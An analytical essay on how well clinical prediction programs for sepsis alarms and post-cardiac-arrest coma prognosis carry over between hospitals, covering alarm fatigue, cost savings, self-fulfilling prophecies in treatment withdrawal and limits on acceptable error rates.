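*Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) attributes these results to overfitting, meaning that the programs had learned peculiarities of hospitals A and B. It also attributes the negative scores to missed cases, which can't be right, because a program that missed every case would score zero. The entry called PhysioNet Example, apparently the organisers' own simple regression model, beat every leader at hospital C, which supports the paper's main argument that researchers should test against simple models.

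But overfitting is probably only part of the explanation. AUROC, the usual measure of ranking, is the probability that a program assigns a higher risk to a random case than to a random non-case. Programs with a high AUROC at hospital A also tended to have a high one at hospital C, with a rank correlation of 0.94. For the competition's score, the same correlation was −0.03. So the programs that ranked patients better at A tended to do so at C too, but their cut-offs between yes and no seem not to have carried over.

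An experiment by Reyna and Clifford supports the same conclusion. They combined the programs by vote, and the combination did modestly better than the individual programs at all three hospitals. A majority was enough to sound the alarm at hospitals A and B, but at hospital C all but one of the selected programs had to agree. Reyna and Clifford chose the stricter rule because they expected the programs to do badly on unfamiliar data. A hospital buying a program could make the same assumption until it had local results.

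Reyna and Clifford caution that hospital C may have differed so much that no program could have performed well there without some of its data. They add that the programs that scored above zero there were too weak to be useful in general, though RadAsadi is an exception, with an overall score of 0.323 against 0.337 for the fifth-placed team. The caution about hospital C is fair to the competitors, but it offers little reassurance about using a program at a new hospital if the program was trained elsewhere, because it too will have been built without that hospital's data.

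#### Scores that look too good

A very high score on this competition's data is a reason to check whether the model had access to later readings. *Set Functions for Time Series* (2019) tested several neural networks on the data, and two scored 0.62 and 0.71, about twice the winner's result. When the researchers blocked access to later readings, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.44. One network had filled gaps in the data using readings from before and after each gap, and the other had probably used later values when it rescaled its inputs.

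Mohammad, Arunachalam and colleagues (2024), in *Early prediction of onset of sepsis in Clinical Setting*, report scores of 0.494 on held-out records from a New York hospital and 0.378 on records collected later. They too filled gaps by interpolation, and they describe an input calculated from the time of discharge from intensive care, which nobody knows while the patient is still there. Both scores may therefore depend partly on information that a live program wouldn't have. Even so, the score was almost a quarter lower on the later records, within one hospital system.

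### Epic's alarm in four health systems

The sepsis alarm that American hospitals use most comes from Epic Systems, a maker of health-record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Independent tests, including one at the University of Michigan in 2021, found that it did poorly at telling patients with sepsis from those without it and gave inaccurate risk estimates. Its AUROC in such tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The first version also counted an order for antibiotics as a sign of sepsis, so it could predict sepsis after a doctor had already begun to treat it.

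Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital adapts to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the health systems, they set the cut-off in each so that the alarm caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases it could score.

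| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sensitivity, cases it could score | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, all cases | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median lead over doctors, in hours | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

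A program's yes-or-no output transfers poorly between hospitals because the same cut-off performs differently at each. Even after local adaptation, a cut-off of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a cut-off of 37 at Emory. If Emory had used Michigan's cut-off, it would have had many more false alarms.

The fourth row corrects for patients whom Wong and colleagues left out. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour and had no blood count. At Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all cases. An alarm that catches 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent catches 42 percent of all cases.

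One of the two rows on false alarms counts patients, and the other counts scores. A positive predictive value of 13 percent means that at Michigan about seven patients were flagged wrongly for each one flagged correctly. But the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so it can flag the same patient dozens of times. Of the scores above the cut-off at Michigan, only one in 35 came within the 12 hours before sepsis. Across the four systems, the share was between 3 and 5 percent. Under the competition's scoring, the break-even share for those 12 hours is about 5.6 percent, so these alerts would have lost slightly more points than they gained before onset, though the competition also rewards an alarm that is still on at onset.

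The second version is clearly better than the first. At the same sensitivity, the first version's positive predictive value in these systems was about half as high, between 7 and 14 percent. Based on published results, Wong and colleagues consider the rival systems COMPOSER, TREWS and Sepsis Watch even more accurate.

Ranking patients by risk more accurately doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms. In *Predicting sepsis onset using a machine learned causal probabilistic network algorithm*, the program SepsisFinder had an AUROC of 0.950, against 0.872 for NEWS2, a score that nurses work out from vital signs. Depending on the cut-off, SepsisFinder gave between 2.5 and 9.9 false alarms for each true one, and NEWS2 gave between 3.4 and 5.9. A hospital that replaced NEWS2 with SepsisFinder and set a low cut-off could therefore get more false alarms for each true one.

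### Whether the alarm tells doctors anything new

An alarm saves time only if it sounds before the doctors act. Wong and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate blood test as the sign that doctors suspected sepsis. When they measured the alarms against that moment, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03, and the median lead was 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The first version did much worse on the same comparison, so this is the best evidence in the study that the second version adds something.

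However, the medians include only correct alarms that came before the doctors. Wong and colleagues don't report how often the doctors were first, so a hospital can't tell from the study what share of its sepsis patients would gain any time. In Oregon, a quarter of the correct alarms were ahead of the doctors by almost no time.

The definition of sepsis causes a further difficulty because it requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with some organ trouble but no real infection, the false alarm counts as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests that this didn't happen often. The definition also leaves out patients with sepsis whom nobody treated. Such data can't identify these patients, although an alarm would have helped them most.

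#### What alarms did to treatment and survival

Wong and colleagues recorded how many patients died, but they didn't design their study to show whether the alarm prevented any deaths. They cite studies of what happened after hospitals switched alarms on. The most convincing is a randomised trial that Tarabichi and colleagues published in 2022. Doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department saw the alarm only for some patients, chosen at random, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Because of the random assignment, the difference is hard to explain by anything other than staff seeing the alarm.

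The evidence on survival is weaker. Boussina and colleagues (2024) found that fewer sepsis patients died after two emergency departments in San Diego introduced COMPOSER than before, but other changes in care over the same period could account for some of the difference. Henry and colleagues (2022) found that patients received antibiotics earlier when a doctor promptly confirmed an alarm from TREWS, but doctors may confirm fastest when a patient is obviously ill.

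A rough calculation suggests how much an alarm could achieve at best. Suppose 10 percent of sepsis patients die, close to the rates in the four health systems, and each hour of earlier treatment lowers the risk by the 4 percent quoted above. Treating 1,000 patients three hours sooner would then prevent about 11 deaths. At a positive predictive value of 20 percent, 1,000 correct flags come with 4,000 wrong ones, or about 360 for each death prevented. If a wrong flag takes ten minutes of a nurse's time, that is 60 hours of work per death prevented, which most hospitals would gladly accept. If a wrong flag usually leads to a course of antibiotics, the burden is much greater. The calculation also assumes that doctors treat the patient as soon as the alarm sounds.

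### When each false alarm weakens the next one

That last assumption becomes less realistic with every false alarm. Reyna and colleagues penalise false alarms partly because of alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to stop responding after many of them. But their score deducts the same 0.05 points for every false hour, however many came before, and gives a correct alarm its full reward even if staff have stopped responding.

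Suppose acting on a correct alarm gains 10 units and acting on a false one loses 1. A hospital can choose between two cut-offs.

| | Low cut-off | High cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms in a year | 100 | 70 |
| False alarms in a year | 400 | 140 |
| Benefit if staff act on every alarm | 600 | 560 |
| Share of alarms that staff act on | 50% | 90% |
| Actual benefit | 300 | 504 |

The low cut-off is ahead by 40 units when every error carries a fixed penalty, but behind by 204 once the response rate is included. In general, the penalty for a false alarm is the time spent on it plus the drop in the response rate multiplied by the value of all later alarms. If one false alarm makes staff 0.1 percentage points less likely to act over a year in which alarms are worth 600 units, it adds 0.6 units to the original penalty of 1. These response rates are assumptions, and a hospital would have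 to measure its own, for instance by recording how often nurses go to the bedside within half an hour of an alarm.

#### Fewer repeats or stronger evidence

Hospitals can silence repeated alarms. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were still false.

Such a rule would score very poorly in the competition. For the patient whose sepsis begins at hour 48, an alarm that sounds at hour 42, falls silent and sounds again at hour 50 has a rescaled score of 0.17, compared with 0.86 for one that stays on. Yet the doctor hears the first warning at the same moment in both cases, and may start treatment at once. The score suits an on-screen light that stays lit while the risk is high. For an alarm that interrupts people, a hospital would do better to score the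 first alert for each patient and apply a separate penalty for every interruption.

Another approach is to wait for more evidence. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a program that sounds its alarm only after a set number of warnings within a set number of hours, both of which doctors can adjust. Suppose this delays the alarm for the same patient from hour 42 to hour 44. The delay lowers the score by 2.1 points, as much as 42 hours of false alarms would. Under the competition's scoring, the rule is worth using if it removes more than 42 hours of false alarms for each sepsis patient. It needs to remove fewer if staff respond more reliably to the remaining alarms because the ward is quieter.

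## Whether the savings are real and the errors are counted

A doctor who responds to a false sepsis alarm usually learns within days that the patient had no sepsis. But if a coma patient is wrongly flagged as unlikely to recover, doctors may withdraw treatment, and the death that follows looks like proof that the flag was right. The savings are uncertain too, because freeing a day in intensive care may not save the hospital much money or help anybody else.

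### What an early decision saves in a Dutch model

*Early EEG for outcome prediction of postanoxic coma* studied 388 patients at two Dutch teaching hospitals. About half had a poor outcome at six months, meaning death, a vegetative state or severe disability. At 24 hours after cardiac arrest, 52 patients had an unfavourable EEG, which was flat, very low in voltage, or consisted of identical bursts separated by near silence. All 52 had a poor outcome, but an unfavourable EEG identified only 29 percent of the patients with poor outcomes.

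Doctors hadn't used these early EEGs to decide on treatment, so the researchers modelled what would have happened if they had. They priced a day in intensive care at €2,015.

| | Usual care | Withdrawal at 24 hours | Withdrawal at 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean intensive-care stay of the 52 patients, in days | 4.1 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Hospital cost per patient, whole group | €19,285 | €18,951 | €19,461 |
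| Change from usual care | – | −€334 | +€176 |

The 52 shorter stays would save about €304,000 (52 × 2.9 days × €2,015), but the net saving was only €126,591 because the hospitals would have to monitor every patient to find those 52. Withdrawal at 72 hours shortens the stays by just 1.1 days, which doesn't cover the cost of monitoring. Resuscitation guidelines advise doctors to wait at least 72 hours, so the policy saves money only if withdrawal happens earlier than the guidelines recommend.

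The researchers think they underestimated the saving, because they left out nursing-home costs and assumed patients would take as long to die after an early withdrawal of treatment as after a late one. They also suspect there was less to save in the Netherlands, because doctors there usually stop treatment promptly once a separate test shows that nerve signals from the wrist don't reach the brain's cortex. The saving might be larger in countries where doctors wait longer.

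Even so, very few errors would cancel the saving. None of the 178 patients with a good outcome and a usable EEG had the unfavourable pattern, but the 95 percent confidence interval for specificity extends down to 98 percent, which would mean errors in about 3.6 of the 178. With that many errors, the whole saving would be lost if each one cost more than about €36,000, the price of 18 days in intensive care. A single error would have to cost more than €126,591, or 63 days, to cancel the saving. At a cost ratio of 3,000 hours (125 days), one error would outweigh the whole saving.

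One of the 52 flagged patients was still alive at six months, with severe disability. The study classes severe disability as a poor outcome, so the flag counts as correct. In the study's model, this patient is alive under all three policies, although withdrawing treatment at 24 hours would probably have been fatal. The claim that early withdrawal leaves long-term mortality unchanged depends on the assumption that this patient would have survived withdrawal.

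### What happened when a hospital adopted the monitoring

A model can assume that doctors act on a result at once. *Changes in diagnostic and care trajectories following use of continuous EEG monitoring* shows what happened in practice, by comparing 355 patients from before a Dutch hospital used continuous EEG for prognosis with 226 from afterwards. The share of patients with a correct prediction rose from 20 to 43 percent, but the researchers measured no change in care:

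| | Estimated change | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of intensive-care stay | 1% longer | 23% shorter to 32% longer |
| Risk of death over 12 months | 7% lower | 32% lower to 27% higher |
| Cost | €1,040 | −€4,672 to €7,078 |

These intervals are too wide to refute the earlier model. The saving it predicts averages about 0.4 days per patient across all 388 patients, or 5 percent of the mean intensive-care stay, and €334 is small compared with the width of the cost interval. The second study makes a large saving unlikely, such as a third off the average stay, but it couldn't have detected the small one the model predicts.

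Most of the additional predictions also could not have shortened a stay. Of the 98 correct predictions in the later period, 37 were of a good outcome, and the hospital didn't change care in response to these. The share of patients with a correct prediction of a poor outcome rose only from 20 to 27 percent. The EEG was the only test behind such a prediction for just 11 of the 226 patients. If each of those 11 had left three days sooner, the average stay would have fallen by about three and a half hours.

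Among patients whose doctors followed the protocol, EEG use did correlate with a shorter stay, so monitoring may save time when doctors act on it. But doctors may find the protocol easier to follow in straightforward cases. If so, the shorter stays reflect differences between the patients rather than an effect of the EEG.

The design has other weaknesses. The later patients were sicker, and the researchers couldn't adjust for changes in the hospital's policy on withdrawing treatment. In the earlier period, 38 percent of patients already had an EEG to look for seizures, which may have influenced their doctors. A trial that withheld the EEG from some patients would give stronger evidence, but the researchers say it would no longer be considered ethical.

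A smaller study looked at the patients for whom a faster prognosis should matter most, those whose doctors withdrew treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* describes a hospital that began to process a blood test for brain injury on site. Doctors then followed prognosis guidelines more closely, but the median intensive-care stay was 4.8 days, compared with 4.6 before. The evidence is weak, with only 69 patients, but it gives no sign that better information frees beds.

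### What the hospital stops spending when a patient leaves

The €2,015 in the Dutch model is a reference price. Such prices are normally averages, calculated by dividing a unit's total spending, including buildings, equipment and wages, by the number of days patients spend there. The marginal cost is what the hospital would save if one patient left a day sooner. It includes drugs, disposable supplies and some tests, but not the wages of nurses already on the rota or the price of a ventilator the hospital has already bought.

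Suppose the marginal cost is a fifth of the average. The 52 shorter stays then save about €61,000 instead of €304,000. Monitoring, after a small saving on other tests, still costs about €177,000, so the policy loses €116,000. It breaks even only if the hospital really avoids at least 58 percent of the reference price. (Some of the monitoring cost is fixed as well, so the true break-even point may be lower.)

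The cost ratio also rises if time is worth less. If a freed day saves the hospital $800, instead of the $4,000 that Shekhar and colleagues suggest, the ratio rises from 125 days to 625. With 48 hours left, the program then avoids a net loss only if no more than about one flag in 313 is wrong, even if wrong flags also save time.

Freeing a bed is more valuable if another patient is waiting for it. Shekhar and colleagues have this benefit in mind, but the average cost of a day doesn't measure it. A free bed may be worth much more than $4,000 a day in a full unit and almost nothing in a half-empty one.

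A hospital could instead count both sides in lives, which avoids putting a price on a life. Suppose 48 hours in the freed bed raise another patient's chance of survival by two percentage points. Fifty flags then save one life, and one wrong flag loses one, so the cost ratio is 50 × 48 = 2,400 hours and the threshold is 98 percent. This calculation holds only while the unit is full, but a program with a constant *s* would count the same savings on a quiet weekend.

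### The errors that leave no trace

*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (2022) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that raises the chance of the outcome it predicts. Suppose a program flags 100 coma patients. With full treatment, 90 would die and 10 would wake up. Doctors can't tell the two groups apart, and they withdraw treatment from 80 of the 100. On average, 8 of the 10 who would have woken up die, and the other 2 wake up.

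The hospital's records therefore show two wrong flags, both harmless, and would show none if doctors acted on every flag. With 48 hours left at each flag and a cost ratio of 1,000 hours, the hospital would calculate a benefit of 80 × 48 − 2 × 1,000 = 1,840 units. Counting the eight deaths instead would give 3,840 − 8,000 = −4,160.

The same problem affects the data that programs learn from. Shekhar and colleagues say that the patients in their data who died did so despite treatment. But Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) report in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* that 867 of 1,677 deaths followed doctors' decisions to withdraw treatment because they expected a poor neurological outcome. Their registry is from Pittsburgh, where one of Benefitter's developers works, so the two sets of patients probably overlap. A program trained on such records learns to identify both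 patients who can't recover and patients whose treatment doctors are likely to withdraw.

This can push patients over the threshold. Suppose a group has a 90 percent risk of death with full treatment. With 48 hours left and a ratio of 1,000 hours, the threshold is 95.2 percent if wrong flags also save time, so the program shouldn't flag them. But if doctors already withdraw treatment from 60 percent of the group, 96 percent die. A program trained on those records predicts a 96 percent risk, which is calibrated to the data, and flags the whole group. If doctors then withdraw treatment from everyone flagged, the whole group dies, and the next version of the program will predict a 100 percent risk. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) calls this a positive feedback loop.

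#### Asking experts what would have happened

To estimate how many such errors there are, Elmer and colleagues asked 38 specialists to review 1,431 patients from the registry. Most had died after doctors withdrew treatment, and the rest had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four specialists discussed each case and then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

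| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought so | All experts thought so |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 64% of patients | 16% |
| 5% or more | 31% | 5% |
| 10% or more | 14% | 1% |

The 64 percent is easy to misread, since a 1 percent chance of recovery still means that 99 in 100 such patients would not recover. If each estimate is set to the lowest value these thresholds allow, the most pessimistic estimates for each patient imply about 6 survivors among the 1,431, and the most optimistic imply about 37. At a ratio of 3,000 hours per survivor, losing 6 to 37 survivors would be equivalent to losing 13 to 78 hours per patient in the group. The hospital would not record any of those losses as errors.

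Nobody can check these estimates. When the researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, the experts recognised them, but those patients' files ran up to discharge, which probably made recovery easy to spot. The experts also knew that the other patients had died. Like everyone else, they had learned to make a prognosis in conditions where a death after withdrawal seems to confirm the doctor's judgement.

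#### Learning only from patients who lived

De-Arteaga, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting neurological recovery with Canonical Autocorrelation Embeddings*, left every patient who died out of the training data so that their program couldn't copy doctors' mistakes. Of the 80 patients who remained, half recovered well. The program looks for patterns of correlation in two hours of EEG and predicts recovery only when its confidence is high. Otherwise it leaves the decision to the doctor.

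The program identified about a third of the patients who did well, at a setting where it wrongly predicted recovery for one in 40 of those who did badly. The researchers then ran it on 31 patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment after at least 36 hours, and it marked five of them as likely to recover. An error rate of one in 40 would produce fewer than one mistaken prediction in this group on average. But that rate is based on a single error in 40 patients, and the true rate could be as high as 13 percent, which would explain four of the five.

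A program that predicts recovery has a great advantage over one that predicts death. If doctors continue treatment because the program wrongly predicted recovery, they eventually see the mistake, and the result is extra days in intensive care rather than an avoidable death. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that neither their program nor a simpler one could identify patients with almost no chance of recovery reliably enough to recommend withdrawing treatment.

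*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests the milder remedy of giving less weight to outcomes that an earlier decision influenced. This reduces the distortion, but the remaining patients aren't a representative sample. Doctors continue treatment mainly when they see some hope, so the program would have little evidence about the patients it is most likely to flag.

#### Following patients whose treatment continued

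The most useful evidence comes from patients whose doctors didn't withdraw treatment. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still comatose after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A year later, a third had a good outcome. Even if all 39 patients excluded because of early withdrawal would have done badly, the share would still be about a quarter.

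In the first week, 2 of the 19 patients with a good outcome and a usable EEG had a "highly malignant" pattern. By the second week, none did. This is consistent with the perfect record of the 24-hour EEG in the Dutch study, because the German researchers recorded later and used a broader category, which included bursts that weren't identical. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* reports no such errors among 43 patients with a good outcome in a Korean registry.

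Combining tests was safer. One patient with a good outcome had two bad signs in the first week, and none had two by day 14. With only 33 good outcomes in the study, however, finding no errors is compatible with an error rate of about 11 percent. Requiring two bad signs also identified fewer than a quarter of the patients who did badly.

Goetze and colleagues also examined the 39 excluded patients. These patients' test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly under continued treatment, and a model estimated at least a 90 percent risk of a poor outcome for 27 of the 30 with complete data. This is good evidence that most of these withdrawals weren't mistakes, but it applies to patients who were still comatose after three days, not to those flagged on the first day.

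### When better accuracy is a warning

A hospital can't rely on accuracy checks to reveal whether a prediction model is harming patients, because the model's accuracy can improve as patients do worse. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the example of a cancer centre that reserves radiotherapy for patients with a long predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a shorter predicted survival, so they no longer get the treatment, although their tumours respond to it best. They die sooner than before, so the model separates long from short survivors better than it did before.

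Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove the result for a simple case with two groups of patients, all of whom received treatment before the program was introduced. If treatment helps both groups and doctors stop giving it to the group with the worse prognosis, the program will appear to rank patients at least as well as before. In the coma example, a rise in ranking ability after the program goes live would therefore be a reason to investigate.

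Van Amsterdam and colleagues' second result is that a program calibrated both before and after its introduction can't have changed anybody's outcome. Doctors either treated patients as before or changed treatment only where the change made no difference. They call such a program useless for treatment decisions, because a prediction is normally meant to improve the patient's outcome. For the coma patient, though, a hospital should want treatment to change only where the change doesn't affect the outcome. The flags would then end only treatment that couldn't help, and the benefit would be the time saved.

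One check is to compare deaths among flagged patients with their predicted risk of death under full treatment. If that risk was correctly predicted to be 95 percent and all of the flagged patients die, 5 in every 100 died because of the flag. But the predictions must come from patients who received full treatment, and such data are scarce. When the predicted risk is above 99 percent, the difference is also too small to detect in a few hundred patients.

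Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test is a trial that gives randomly chosen care-givers access to the program and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other care-givers' patients. For coma patients, if half die anyway, detecting one extra death per 100 would take about 39,000 patients in each group, even if every patient had a different doctor. An increase that small would still be a serious harm. At the Dutch model's saving of €334 per patient, it would mean one extra death for every €33,400 saved.

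### What the 72-hour rule does to the savings

Guidelines deal with this uncertainty through the 72-hour minimum wait. *Predicting in-hospital cardiac arrest outcomes* reports that in 2020 the American Heart Association began to count the 72 hours from the patient's return to normal temperature instead of from the restart of the heart, which postponed the judgement by two to three days for cooled patients. Goetze and colleagues add that guidelines on disorders of consciousness advise doctors not to assume a poor prognosis for everyone in the first 28 days.

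Waiting matters because some patients who recover well wake late. In the Pittsburgh registry, half the patients with a good outcome woke within 47 hours of the arrest, but a quarter took longer than 91. Doctors who withdrew treatment for neurological reasons did so after a median of 76 hours, and in a quarter of cases within 37. At least a quarter of these withdrawals, and possibly almost half, therefore came before 72 hours. *Preliminary Prognostication for Good Neurological Outcomes in the Early Stage of Post-Cardiac Arrest Care* also describes early withdrawal as common despite the guidelines.

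If doctors do wait, most of the savings in the benefit formula disappear. The coma patient's recording lasts 72 hours, so a flag at hour 24 earns 48 units in the formula. But if monitoring began soon after the arrest, doctors wouldn't act on the flag until hour 72, when no time is left to save. Benefitter's longest recordings lasted 96 hours, so a flag could save little more than a day even in those. If one wrong flag counts as much as 3,000 saved hours, saving 24 hours per flag offsets one wrong flag in 125. An early flag might still give relatives time to prepare and doctors time to arrange more tests, but the formula includes neither benefit.

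### Pricing a death by its lawsuit

If *M* is the expected cost of a lawsuit, an error costs the hospital money only when a family sues. A family has little reason to sue over a death that looked inevitable, and little chance of proving that the patient would have woken up. Errors that are harder to detect therefore lower *M*, which lets the program make more of them. Suppose one wrongful death in 50 leads to costs of $500,000. Each error then costs $10,000 on average, the same as 60 hours of care at $4,000 a day. With 48 hours left and wrong flags counted as saving time, the threshold drops to 20 percent, so the program would flag even patients with almost an 80 percent chance of waking up.

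Damages also often depend on lost earnings, so a hospital that used them to price errors would need less evidence to give up on a retired cleaner than on a young surgeon.

The deeper problem is that the savings and the errors affect different people. The hospital spends less, or the next patient gets a bed, while a patient who would have woken up dies and cannot be compensated. The net benefit can be positive however unfairly these losses are distributed. Raising *M* makes such deaths rarer, but enough saved hours can still outweigh one in the total.

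The tradeoff is different when the gain and the risk belong to the same person. Radboudumc's *Bias in research on neuroprognostication* explains that doctors regard self-fulfilling prophecies as unavoidable because the alternative is to keep some patients alive in conditions they would never have accepted. Continuing treatment, the default action, harms these patients, and the convention of setting its benefit to zero ignores that harm. Elmer and colleagues likewise accept that relatives can make a sound decision to end treatment even when recovery is possible. Someone who would refuse weeks of intensive care for a 1 percent chance of waking up has in effect chosen a threshold of 99 percent. The patient's preference is a much better reason to stop than the price of a bed, but acting on it requires an honest estimate of the chance of waking up, which hidden errors make harder to give.

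### A limit on errors and the price it implies

Many doctors would rather set a maximum error rate than assign a cost to each error. *Prognostication after cardiac arrest*, a survey by Steinberg, Callaway and colleagues, found that medical providers accepted a false positive rate of at most 0.1 percent for withdrawing treatment and 1 percent for continuing it. The researchers add that current tests may not be able to achieve rates this low.

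Pham, Keijzer and colleagues (2022) compared three EEG programs in *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma*. They chose cut-offs that gave a specificity above 99 percent on the training data, because a wrong prediction of a poor outcome could lead doctors to withdraw treatment. At three other hospitals, the best program at 24 hours identified 54 percent of the patients with a poor outcome and made no false predictions, though the confidence interval for its false positive rate extended to 2 percent. At 12 hours, all three programs had a false positive rate of 3 percent, compared with the intended limit of 1 percent.

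Setting a limit on the error rate therefore doesn't guarantee that a test stays within it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent, researchers would need about 3,000 patients with a good outcome and no errors among them. The Dutch cost study had 178 patients with a good outcome. Researchers would also need to know that doctors hadn't withdrawn treatment from anyone because of the test.

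The argument for a limit on errors is that it protects every patient equally. It doesn't loosen when the unit is full or when families rarely sue, and no number of saved hours justifies an exception. Critics usually reply that a hospital that refuses to say how many saved hours would outweigh an error still makes decisions that imply a number. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients would die and 500 would wake up, 48 hours remain, and only correct flags save time.

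| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected wrong flags | 0.5 | 5 |
| Correct flags | 150 | 250 |
| Hours saved | 7,200 | 12,000 |

A hospital that chooses the strict cut-off gives up another 4,800 hours of savings to avoid 4.5 more errors, so it treats an error as worse than losing 1,067 hours. But it also accepts half an error to save 7,200 hours, so it treats an error as less bad than losing 14,400 hours. At $4,000 a day, the implied price of an error is between about $178,000 and $2.4 million. The constrained method of Qiu and colleagues recovers such prices automatically.

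The reply's arithmetic is correct, and a hospital should do this calculation before it adopts a limit. If only 24 hours remain, the same limit implies half the price, and the hospital may not be able to explain why. But the hospital may not have based its limit on a price. It may hold that no patient should face more than a certain risk of wrongful death for someone else's benefit, whatever the savings, and the price then follows from that rule.

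The two approaches can be combined. The limit determines which patients a program may flag, and the price determines whether the remaining flags are worth the cost of monitoring. In the Dutch model, those flags would not be worth the cost for a hospital that also followed the 72-hour rule, even if it counted no errors.
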